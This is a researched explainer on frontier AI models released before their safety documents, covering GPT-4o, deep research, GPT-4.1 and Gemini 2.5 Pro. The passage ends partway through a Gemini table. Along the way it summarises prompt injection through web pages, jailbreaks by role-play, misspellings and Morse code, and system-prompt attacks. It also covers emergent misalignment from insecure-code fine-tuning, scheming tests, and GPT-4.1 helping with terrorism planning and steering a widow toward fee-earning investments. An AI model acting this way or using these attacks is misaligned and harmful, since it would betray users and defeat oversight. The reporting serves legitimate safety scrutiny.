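# Frontier AI models released before their safety documentation

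## What safety documents are and when developers promised to publish them

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, that are among the most capable anyone has built. Their developers usually publish a document with each major model that reports how they tested it for danger and what they found. The tests cover ordinary faults, such as biased or false answers, and dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each made at least one major model available to users before publishing such a document. In most cases the developer published it later, and in a few it never did.

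The term *safety document* covers any published account of one model's safety testing that includes the results. A safety framework is a developer's general policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model crosses a threshold, and it contains no test results.

Some readers want the document on the day the model is released. A software firm that sells a tool to hospitals can switch it to a new model within hours of release, and its engineers would first want to know where the model fails and which attacks got past its safeguards. Outside researchers read the document to see how the developer tested the model, look for flaws in the method and compare the results with their own. Governments can use it to judge whether a developer followed its own framework, though they sometimes have other ways of finding out. Google, for example, had given earlier Gemini models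 to a British government institute for testing (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). A small business or a university group rarely gets such access, so it depends much more on what the developer publishes.

### Kinds of document

A *model card* is a short, structured summary of a model's design, intended uses, test results and limits. Google and xAI mostly use this name, as in Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *system card* is usually longer and describes the model as deployed, its safety tests and the safeguards around it. OpenAI and Anthropic prefer this name. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, for example, contains test results and a scorecard of risk levels.

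A *technical report* is written like a research paper on a model or family of models, and it may cover safety at length or barely at all. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023 also contains a system card, attached at the end. Some developers also publish a separate report under their safety framework, which gives the model's results on each dangerous capability named in the framework. Google published one for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, alongside an ordinary model card.

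Hardly anyone distinguishes between these names in practice. Nolan and Kahn treat "system card" and "model card" as synonyms, and California law accepts either. A document's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the developer has reported its safety tests. A reader has to check whether the document describes tests of the specific model and gives their results.

### The pledges and the law

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". In each report, a company should describe its safety tests, what it found in adversarial testing (in which testers try to make the model misbehave), any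 serious limits on performance and the model's effects on society, such as bias. Companies need only publish what they can responsibly disclose about dangerous capabilities.

The words "within scope" narrow the promise considerably. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly target frontier models. The text limits them to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", and it names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that made up that frontier. It is unclear whether this threshold is fixed at its July 2023 level or rises as the frontier advances. If it is fixed, almost every major release of 2025 required a report. If it rises, a report is required only for a model that beats everything already on the market, which excludes a company's cheaper or smaller models. Nolan and Kahn, in an article on the allegation that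 Google broke its pledges, read the threshold as rising and still consider Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly in scope.

The sixth commitment sets no deadline for publishing a report. The nearest thing to one is in the preamble, which gives companies a duty to make sure products are safe before introducing them to the public and includes making test results public as part of that duty. A generous reading could require publication before launch. The sixth commitment's stated purpose, that users should understand the systems they use, supports that reading, since a report that arrives a month after they start using a system is of limited help. But a developer that publishes a month after launch has still published a report for the release, and has not clearly broken any of the wording.

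The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large industrial democracies, agreed a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. The code is voluntary, and Google was among the organisations that endorsed it. It covers more systems than the White House text because it applies to "advanced AI systems" in general, whether or not they surpass the current frontier. The third action in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* calls for "publishing transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases". Under the code, these reports should be clear enough for the businesses that deploy a system, and for its users, to interpret its output.

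The code also asks developers to keep the reports up to date, but it sets no date for the first version. A later scheme for monitoring the code did not fill this gap, because companies' responses describe their practices as a whole and are not safety documents for particular models. The scheme started on 7 February 2025, and the first responses, from 19 companies, appeared that April, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

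At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed to further commitments. They included all the developers that had signed at the White House, as well as xAI, which had not. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), reproduced by the policy archive AGORA, repeats the pledge to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, as one of several "current best practices". Its seventh paragraph adds a promise of public transparency about how each company assesses and manages severe risks, except where publishing information would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". A company that withholds information on these grounds should still share it with trusted parties such as its home government.

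No outside body decides when that exception applies, so each company weighs its own secrets against the public's interest. The exception concerns what a company discloses, not when it does so. The Seoul commitments set one deadline, which was for each company to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. They set no deadline for reports on individual models.

All three texts are much firmer about testing than about publication. The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before deploying a model, and the G7 code calls for testing before a system goes on the market. A developer that does this has at least some results by launch day, but the pledges do not specify whether it must have written them up by then.

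OpenAI had also made its own promise, in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to maintain a frequently updated public scorecard of the risk level in each category it tracks, before and after safeguards. This promise, too, did not tie updates to the day a model was released. According to the 2024 post *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard*, OpenAI first published an overall rating of medium risk for GPT-4o, without the breakdown by category.

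California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). That was too late for the releases of 2024 and 2025, but the law covers xAI's 2026 Grok models if they are large enough. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic facts such as its intended uses, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A developer may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes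 and justifies the redaction. Only the large developers can be penalised, and only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The European Union has a code of practice, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes as a voluntary tool for complying with its AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, a developer gives a Model Report to the regulator, the EU's AI Office, by the time it places the model on the market. The developer may take up to 15 business days longer if the office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report at once. The office can enforce the AI Act's rules on new models from August 2026, a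 year after the rules began to apply, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Senator Wiener's office said the bill, which he wrote, "codifies these voluntary commitments". The bill goes further than the commitments on timing, because none of the three pledges contains anything like its phrase "before, or concurrently with".

### How to count a delay

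The *documentation delay* of a model is the number of days from when the public could first use it, whatever the release was called, to when its developer published the first safety document for it. Paying subscribers count as members of the public, even if the subscription is expensive, because anyone with the money can subscribe, but testers hand-picked by the developer do not. A card for an earlier model does not count as a safety document for the new one, and neither does a bare statement that the new model is of medium risk, since that describes no tests. A model without a safety document has no final delay, only a date by which none had been published.

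A short delay does not mean that a safety document is good, since even a thin report has a delay of zero days if it is published at launch. Nolan and Kahn mention that Meta's safety report for its Llama 4 models drew criticism for being short and thin.

Developers can dispute the starting point, because they seldom release a model all at once. Many models first reach the public as an *experimental* or *preview* release, which anyone eligible can use but which the developer labels as not final. *General availability* follows, sometimes months later, when the developer declares the model a finished and supported product. A developer may also use a *staged release*, giving one group, such as top-tier subscribers, the model before everyone else.

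Suppose a developer opens an experimental version of a model to the public on 1 March, publishes the model card on 15 May and declares general availability on 1 June. The card is 75 days late if counted from the first public use, but 17 days early if counted from general availability. Both counts are correct, so a company and its critics can disagree in good faith about whether the card was late.

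The developer's count has some merit. A preview may still change, and a card written for it could be out of date by the final release. Opening a model gradually can also be a precaution. The EU code lists staged access among its examples of safety measures, including expanding access gradually based on what the developer observes after release. A rule that counts from the first stage might therefore seem to penalize developers for being careful.

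The argument for counting from first public use is that calling a model a preview does not change what it can do. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack gets the same help from a preview, and a business can build on one. Developers can still stage a release carefully under this rule. They can limit early access to testers they have vetted, which does not count as public use, or publish a preliminary card and revise it. The voluntary pledges leave the question open because they refer to "releases" or to deploying a model without defining either term or mentioning previews. The California statute, as reproduced in AGORA, defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A preview open to millions of people would seem to meet that definition, though a developer could try to argue that its primary purpose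 is evaluation.

The end date is usually printed on the document, but the printed date can be too early or too late. The UK government's web page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows both a publication date, 21 May 2024, and a last update, 7 February 2025, with a note that the update added more signatories. If the page showed only the later date, a reader would place the Seoul commitments almost nine months too late.

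An "updated" label can make a safety document seem to have been published earlier than it was. In the summer of 2024, OpenAI's page for GPT-4o had a short "Risk Scorecard" section marked "Updated May 8, 2024", five days before the date of the first archived version of the page. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* lists archived copies that show the page without the section on 24 July and with it on 26 July, so the section was added at least eleven weeks after the date printed on it. The label may simply record when OpenAI finished the assessment, but anyone who took it for a publication date would have concluded that the scorecard was there at launch. An "updated" label is therefore not enough to establish when a delay ended without other evidence, such as a dated announcement or the last archived copy without the document and the first with it.

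## GPT-4o and deep research: OpenAI publishes after the first users have access

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. It published the system card 87 days later, on 8 August. In February 2025 it released deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published the card 23 days after the first subscribers got access. OpenAI explained the second delay by saying that the first release was limited and that the card would come with the wider one.

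### GPT-4o

OpenAI offered GPT-4o's text and image features from the first day, including to free users, according to AI News. It planned to test a new voice mode with paying subscribers within weeks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorted dangerous capabilities into four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself or speed up AI research. OpenAI rated each one low, medium, high or critical, and it could deploy only models that scored medium or below after safeguards. At launch it stated that GPT-4o did not score above medium in any category, but not which scores were low and which were medium. Readers learned only that the model had met OpenAI's bar for release, which the release already implied. OpenAI also said that more than 70 outside experts had red-teamed the model,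 or tested it adversarially, but it did not publish their findings.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, objected in *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* that neither this statement nor the overall "medium" added in late July was the scorecard OpenAI had promised. OpenAI had also not explained how it had tested the model. He was most frustrated that OpenAI took credit for following its framework without admitting that it was behind. If it had said so and explained its plan, he wrote, that "would probably be fine". He also suspected that OpenAI had not decided between low and medium in some categories, though his objection did not depend on this.

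OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) finally gave the risk rating for each category, which was medium for persuasion and low for everything else. Persuasion only just reached medium. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o's political articles and chatbot conversations were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they were more persuasive in three cases out of twelve. The model's voice was less persuasive than a human's and was rated low risk. In cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the model ten attempts at each of 172 hacking exercises. It solved 19 percent of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1 percent at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks testing whether it could replicate itself.

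The card reported that in rare cases during testing, the model had started to imitate the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI built a classifier to cut off such conversations. Stein-Perlman welcomed the card as most of what he had wanted, but thought it gave too little detail about the Preparedness tests.

The web and PDF versions of OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) have the same date but different results for one test, which measured how often the model avoided unsafe answers. The scores are 0.99 for text and 1.0 for audio on the web page, but 0.95 and 0.93 in the PDF.

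### Testing that continued after the GPT-4o launch

OpenAI wrote in the card that external red-teaming of GPT-4o ran from early March to late June 2024. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, infers that about two and a half months of this came before the launch, which leaves about six weeks after it. The number of red-teamers also rose from more than 70 in the launch announcement to more than 100 in the card. When the card came out, Dixit (2024), in *GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk, according to OpenAI's latest assessment*, described it as an account of evaluations conducted before the May release, which is only partly right because the red-teaming continued until late June.

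Much of the late testing probably concerned voice, which the public did not have yet. OpenAI divided the red-teaming into four phases but did not give separate dates for each. Testers in every phase used versions that accepted audio, and those in the last phase used the new voice mode in the iPhone app. Testing of the voice mode in June could therefore still have come before its release, and a card published on 13 May could not have included those results.

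This does not account for all of the late work. After the text version was out, OpenAI brought in two independent organisations, METR and Apollo Research, to check it for dangerous abilities. METR tested an agent built on GPT-4o on 86 long tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity, and found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo tested for scheming, by which it means an AI gaming the people and systems that oversee it, and considered catastrophic scheming unlikely. If either organisation had found a serious problem, the public would already have been using the model. Red-teaming of GPT-4o's API, the interface through which other companies build on the model, was still going on when OpenAI wrote the card.

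The voice tests also don't explain why OpenAI held back the text results. OpenAI had run a "final sweep" of its Preparedness evaluations before launch, so it had those results in some form by May. It could have published them then and added the voice results in August.

### Deep research and the staged-release explanation

OpenAI announced deep research on 2 February 2025 in *Introducing deep research*. A user asks a question, and the tool spends 5 to 30 minutes searching and reading before it writes a report with citations. It ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. At first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could use it, with a limit of 100 queries, according to Platformer's *ChatGPT's deep research might be the first good agent*. Pro subscribers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area did not get access until 5 February.

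The announcement included capability scores but no safety results. Deep research scored 26.6 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, compared with 9.1 percent for OpenAI's earlier model o1. OpenAI wrote that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" and expected to open the tool to Plus subscribers in about a month if all safety checks continued to meet its standards.

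Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, found this too vague. Zvi Mowshowitz's *We're in Deep Research* (2025) quotes him asking whether OpenAI had run automated tests but not yet done any red-teaming, or whether it would withdraw the tool if a later test produced a "high" rating. Brundage accepted the case for releasing models gradually, but said this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

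On 3 February OpenAI added a paragraph to the announcement. It said it had tested the early version of o3 before release and rated it medium risk, and had also tested the risks of web browsing. It said it would publish a system card "when we widen access to Plus users". OpenAI published the card and gave Plus users access on 25 February.

The explanation has three parts: OpenAI finished the necessary tests before anyone outside had access, the Pro release was limited, and the duty to publish begins with a wider release. Mowshowitz, who asked OpenAI about it, reported where the company drew the line. Making a model available to Plus subscribers, free users or API customers triggered the duty to share safety information, while a release to Pro subscribers alone did not. (In later cases developers gave other reasons: OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and Google pointed to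 the "experimental" label on Gemini 2.5 Pro.)

GPT-4o fails this test. OpenAI offered the model to free users on launch day, 13 May 2024, so the system card was due that day under the rule OpenAI described in 2025. The staged-release explanation could apply only to the voice mode.

### Whether the testing was finished

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) says that before the Pro launch, the company carried out safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews, strengthened privacy protections, and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the Preparedness results before it sets a rating. OpenAI announced the medium rating on 3 February, so by then it must have had results that its reviewers could read.

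OpenAI continued testing between the two dates. It wrote that its work had revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it "took the time before broadening the release" for more human probing and automated tests of "select risks". It did not list those risks or date the individual results, so readers cannot tell which numbers in the card it already had on 2 February.

Most of the changes that can be dated are to the product. eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* lists images embedded in reports, better handling of uploaded documents and an increase in the Pro limit from 100 to 120 queries a month. OpenAI does not identify any safeguard in the card as added after the Pro launch, and the overall rating was medium on both dates.

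The extra weeks of testing are reasonable in a staged release, but they are a weaker reason for publishing nothing in the meantime. Any tests complete enough to justify the Pro release were also complete enough for a preliminary system card.

### How limited the Pro release was

The price of Pro kept the group smaller, and a smaller group is easier for OpenAI to monitor for misuse. Willison (2025) noted on the day of the wider release that Plus cost $20 a month, a tenth of the price of Pro. Pro subscribers could use deep research only inside ChatGPT, so nobody could build it into another product or run it thousands of times an hour.

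But price was the only real barrier. As Mowshowitz pointed out, a subscriber could use a VPN (which disguises a user's location) if their country was excluded, and open several accounts to get more queries. Each Pro subscriber had also been getting 100 queries a month since 2 February, ten times as many as the Plus subscribers whose arrival prompted OpenAI to publish the card.

Whether the limits helped depends on the risk. A mass persuasion campaign needs a large volume of text quickly and cheaply. OpenAI argued in the card that deep research was poorly suited to this because it was slow, expensive and restricted to a small number of queries. Someone planning a biological attack might need only a few good answers, and $200 is unlikely to deter them. Restricting access to a smaller group reduces the number of potential attackers, but each of them still gets the full capability.

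Mowshowitz had some sympathy for OpenAI. He thought the tool was probably safe and that its low speed and limited volume might make it mostly harmless. He still considered the release strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. He suspected that OpenAI had rushed it out in response to R1, a widely discussed model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He worried more about how OpenAI would behave when the pressure and stakes were higher.

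### What Pro subscribers could not have known

OpenAI rated deep research medium in all four categories. GPT-4o had reached medium in only one, but its overall rating was also medium because the highest category determines the overall score.

| Category | GPT-4o | Deep research | Main finding for deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | Medium | Solved 47 percent of professional-level hacking exercises without web access |
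| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Low | Medium | Could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat |
| Persuasion | Medium (borderline) | Medium | Its arguments beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 percent of the time |
| Model autonomy | Low | Medium | Fixed 68 percent of a set of real software problems, but did poorly on AI research tasks |

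Pro subscribers had no rating on the first of the 23 days, and for the other 22 they knew only that the overall rating was medium, the same as GPT-4o's. They did not know that deep research was the first model OpenAI had rated medium in cybersecurity. Even without web access, it solved nearly three times as many college-level hacking exercises as o1. It scored higher with web access, but OpenAI found that this was mainly because the model had looked up published solutions.

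The most serious warning was in the biology results. Several tests indicated that OpenAI's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and the company expected them to reach that point in the near future. They would then be rated "high," and OpenAI's framework did not allow it to deploy a model still rated high after safeguards. The released version refused the detailed questions about making biological weapons, and outside experts judged that it would not fully enable an average novice. The card therefore does not show that OpenAI broke its own rule by releasing the tool, but it does show that the model was close to a high rating, which its "medium" rating did not convey.

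Other results concerned risks to subscribers. Deep research reads web pages written by strangers, and an attacker can hide instructions in them, a technique called prompt injection. Such an attack might make the tool recommend the wrong product or expose private information from the conversation. OpenAI tested ten kinds of attack. Before safety training, the most successful kind, which used images, worked in about 19 percent of attempts. After training, it worked in under 3 percent (one attempt in 38), and eight of the ten kinds never worked. OpenAI warned that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests. Subscribers deciding in mid-February whether to upload confidential files had none of these figures, only OpenAI's statement that it had "added new mitigations".

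The tool's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, was also unknown. On a standard set of such prompts, it avoided unsafe answers 93 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for o1 and 89 percent for GPT-4o. Red-teamers got past some refusals with role-play, deliberate misspellings and Morse code. One red-teamer used the tool to find the social media and communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

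OpenAI did disclose some weaknesses at launch, warning in its announcement that deep research could invent facts, confuse rumours with reliable information and fail to show when it was uncertain. The card gave figures for some of these problems. In a test about people, for instance, the tool gave false information in 13 percent of cases, though OpenAI thought that outdated answers in the test had inflated the figure.

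Pro subscribers began using deep research on 2 February, before OpenAI published its system card. They could have consulted the card for o3-mini, a smaller model, which OpenAI had published two days before deep research came out. But they would have underestimated deep research's cybersecurity capabilities, because it did much better than o3-mini on the college-level and professional exercises. OpenAI later wrote in the deep research card that "informing the world about these improved cybersecurity capabilities" was a necessary part of preparing for models with a high rating.

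## GPT-4.1: no system card, then partial test results

OpenAI published its system cards for GPT-4o and deep research late, and it decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1. It released the model through its API on 14 April 2025, and a spokesperson said the next day that it would not have a system card. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT on 14 May, 30 days after the API release, it published some of the model's safety scores on a new web page.

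### The release and OpenAI's reason

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, all developers could use GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, from the first day. OpenAI wrote that the three models outperformed GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". The biggest gains were in coding. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o 33.2 percent. GPT-4.1 could also take in about eight times as much text at once as GPT-4o, and it cost 26 percent less for a typical query. OpenAI recommended it for building agents, systems that carry out tasks independently.

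OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* that the model had no system card because it "is not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expanded on this a month later, writing that GPT-4.1 adds no "new modalities or ways of interacting with the model" and "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, 2025). He concluded that its safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models".

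This is a reasonable argument about dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI has tested a stronger model and judged it safe to release, a weaker one that works in the same way is unlikely to be more dangerous if misused. GPT-4o's voice mode had introduced a new kind of risk, but GPT-4.1 had no comparable feature. OpenAI released o3 two days after GPT-4.1, so Heidecke's comparison was not available on launch day, but GPT-4.1 could be compared with other documented models instead. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) had been out since December, and o1 beat GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions (75.7 percent to 66.3) and by a wider margin on competition mathematics.

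Critics answered that GPT-4.1 was ahead on the tasks that mattered to its buyers. OpenAI reported that it scored higher than o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, told TechCrunch that the improvements made a safety report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk.

The coding argument is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had already documented deep research, which did better on a similar set of software problems. The critics have a stronger argument about how OpenAI sold GPT-4.1. The company announced that it would switch off GPT-4.5 Preview in the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many tasks and much cheaper. OpenAI was therefore moving customers from a model that had a system card to one that didn't.

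Heidecke's argument does not address refusals and jailbreaks, which system cards also cover. A stronger model's results on those tests reveal little about how a weaker model would perform.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave CyberScoop a more formal defence for its article *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. The spokesperson cited OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, which focuses on releases with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards reports do not address. The spokesperson also cited a 2023 OpenAI post that limits its commitments to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House commitments contain the same limit, which exempts GPT-4.1 only if the frontier it refers to rises over time.

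Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agreed that system cards were voluntary but called them the industry's main tool for transparency. TechCrunch pointed out that, before the UK's 2023 AI summit, OpenAI had described them as "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

### What outsiders found in April

SplxAI, a company that sells security testing for AI systems, published *The Missing GPT-4.1 Safety Report* (2025) eight days after GPT-4.1's release. The company's researchers built a chatbot for a fictional financial firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions a business writes for its chatbot, told it to stick to finance, keep a planted password secret and resist manipulation. The researchers then ran more than 1,000 simulated attacks in 11 categories against GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

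With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 failed more than twice as often as GPT-4o according to SplxAI's summary, and three times as often according to its main text. After the researchers edited the prompt to follow OpenAI's advice for GPT-4.1, the model still failed three times as many tests as GPT-4o. The clearest difference was in requests outside the chatbot's job, such as answering trivia questions or writing code. GPT-4o carried out about 9 percent of these and GPT-4.1 nearly 30 percent.

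Finally, they wrote a new prompt from scratch, and GPT-4.1 rejected most of the attacks. Dominik Jurinčić, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that this took four to five hours. SplxAI's explanation is that GPT-4.1 follows instructions more literally, so a business has to spell out everything the chatbot must not do, whereas GPT-4o needed less spelled out.

SplxAI had a commercial interest in alarming results, and it kept its full list of attacks private, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly. A finance chatbot that answers a trivia question is also more a nuisance than a danger. The finding still mattered to any business that planned to switch models and keep its old prompt. OpenAI had recommended "being explicit and specific in prompts", but only as general advice, without warning that old security instructions might stop working.

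On 23 April, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans reported a more disturbing difference. His team had found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on one narrow bad habit can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. They trained models on answers to coding requests that contained security holes the user was not told about, then asked them neutral questions on other subjects. Some answers praised Nazis or called for AI to enslave humans. In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) said that GPT-4.1 gave such answers substantially more often than GPT-4o.

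In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) later reported misaligned answers at a rate of roughly 20 percent for GPT-4o and about 50 percent for GPT-4.1. GPT-4o without the extra training never gave such answers to the same questions, and training on secure code did not produce the effect. The experiment therefore shows how GPT-4.1 responds to bad training data, not that the ordinary model is malicious. The result is relevant to customers who fine-tune the model themselves. The team had first published the effect in February 2025, so OpenAI might not have tested for it even if it had written a system card.

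### The safety evaluations hub

On 14 May OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini to all ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that both models had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and direct readers to the company's new safety evaluations hub for the results. The hub is a web page that lists several OpenAI models' scores on the same tests, which makes the models easier to compare than separate system cards do.

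VentureBeat (2025) reported GPT-4.1's scores. The table sets them against the usual contents of OpenAI's system cards.

| Usual part of a system card | What the hub had for GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Refusing prohibited requests in text | 0.99 on standard requests, 0.86 on harder ones |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks, 0.23 on StrongReject |
| Factual accuracy | 0.40 on short factual questions, 0.63 on questions about people |
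| Putting the system prompt before a user's conflicting request | 0.71 |
| Refusing prohibited requests that include images | Nothing |
| Dangerous-capability results and risk ratings | Nothing |
| Findings of outside testers | Nothing |
| Account of the safeguards | Nothing |

Most of the published scores were typical of OpenAI models. GPT-4.1 scored 0.86 on the harder refusal test, close to the 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-4.5 that OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* had reported. Its 0.71 for conflicting instructions was within the 0.50 to 0.85 range that eWeek reported across the models on the hub.

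GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test that applies known jailbreak techniques to harmful requests. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) explains that the score counts only the most effective 10 percent of techniques for each request. The result means that GPT-4.1 held up poorly against the attacks that worked best on it, not that 77 percent of all jailbreaks succeeded. This score is the better guide to the threat from a determined attacker, who can try many techniques and keep whichever works. The model's 0.96 on human-written jailbreaks may indicate stronger safety for typical users, as VentureBeat suggested.

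GPT-4.1 also did worse on StrongReject than o3 and the small GPT-4o mini. Anyone who had followed Heidecke's argument and relied on o3's system card would have overestimated GPT-4.1's resistance to these attacks. Developers had been building on the model for a month before OpenAI published the score.

### What was still missing

The hub's largest gap is in dangerous capabilities, with no results for biology, cybersecurity or autonomy. OpenAI's phrase "standard safety evaluations" does not make clear whether the company ran such tests on GPT-4.1 and kept the results private, or judged them unnecessary. Either choice could be defensible for a model weaker than o3, but a short system card could have stated which one OpenAI made and why. The card would probably not have rated persuasion, since OpenAI had dropped that category from its framework in April.

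The hub covered only text, which is a smaller gap but an odd one, because OpenAI had advertised GPT-4.1's skill with images. The GPT-4.5 card included a test of combined text and images, which showed that the model avoided unsafe answers 99 percent of the time but answered only 31 percent of the harmless requests.

OpenAI described the hub as a "snapshot" and advised people to read it alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments, but it had published neither for GPT-4.1. The hub describes tests and gives the model's results, so it meets the minimum for a safety document, though it never met the fuller standard of a system card. GPT-4.1 therefore has a documentation delay of 30 days.

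### Later results, and the model's retirement

More test results appeared on 27 August 2025, when OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic published tests of each other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, used an AI agent to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models. When system prompts encouraged them to, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o often helped with plainly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks. Usually the agent only had to ask directly. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 proposed risky investments for a 68-year-old retired widow because they would earn her adviser higher fees.

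These results call for some caution because Anthropic's model Claude scored the conversations, and OpenAI had relaxed some of the external filters that might have stopped such answers in practice. Anthropic also found many of the same faults in Claude Opus 4, though that model was more resistant.

OpenAI's parallel post (OpenAI, 2025) reported results for GPT-4.1 alongside those for Anthropic's models. Like the hub, it covered jailbreaks, false answers and conflicting instructions, and it added tests for scheming. This is the closest OpenAI came to a fuller document, but the post was mainly about Anthropic's models and gave no risk ratings for GPT-4.1.

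There is no sign that OpenAI later published a system card for GPT-4.1. The June 2025 release notes for o3-pro referred readers to the o3 card because the two products used the same underlying model, but the notes for GPT-4.1 refer only to the hub. ConductAtlas' *Model System Cards*, a third-party record from July 2026, names several cards on OpenAI's safety page and none for GPT-4.1, though the list may be incomplete. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 305 days after the first release, but kept it available to developers through the API.

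## Gemini 2.5 Pro: three weeks without a model card

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public and described it as its most capable model yet, but published no safety document with it. A short model card followed 22 days later, on 16 April, and on 28 April Google added the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities. The model had passed one of Google's internal warning thresholds for hacking, although Google judged that it was still short of the level it considers dangerous.

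### From launch to the last update

Google named the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental". Anyone could use it for free from the first day, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Within days, the newsletter Transformer pointed out that the launch announcement did not contain the word "safety". OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently warned that their models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Gemini 2.5 Pro was supposedly better than those models, and without a model card nobody outside Google could tell whether it posed a greater risk of this kind. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, had not answered the newsletter's questions by publication.

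On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report with more safety information, along with model cards, was "forthcoming". The next day Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the card was delayed because Google considered the model an "experimental" release. Google had still not published a card on 9 April, when Fortune ran Nolan and Kahn's article.

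The first card is dated 16 April, and an Internet Archive copy that PauseAI links to is good evidence for that date. The Archive captured it at 04:41 UTC on 17 April, when it was still the evening of 16 April in California. By then Google was calling the model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". TIME and PauseAI's timeline both date the expanded card to 28 April.

| Date in 2025 | Days after release | What Google published |
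|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | The model, without a safety document |
| 16 April | 22 | A model card with five safety scores |
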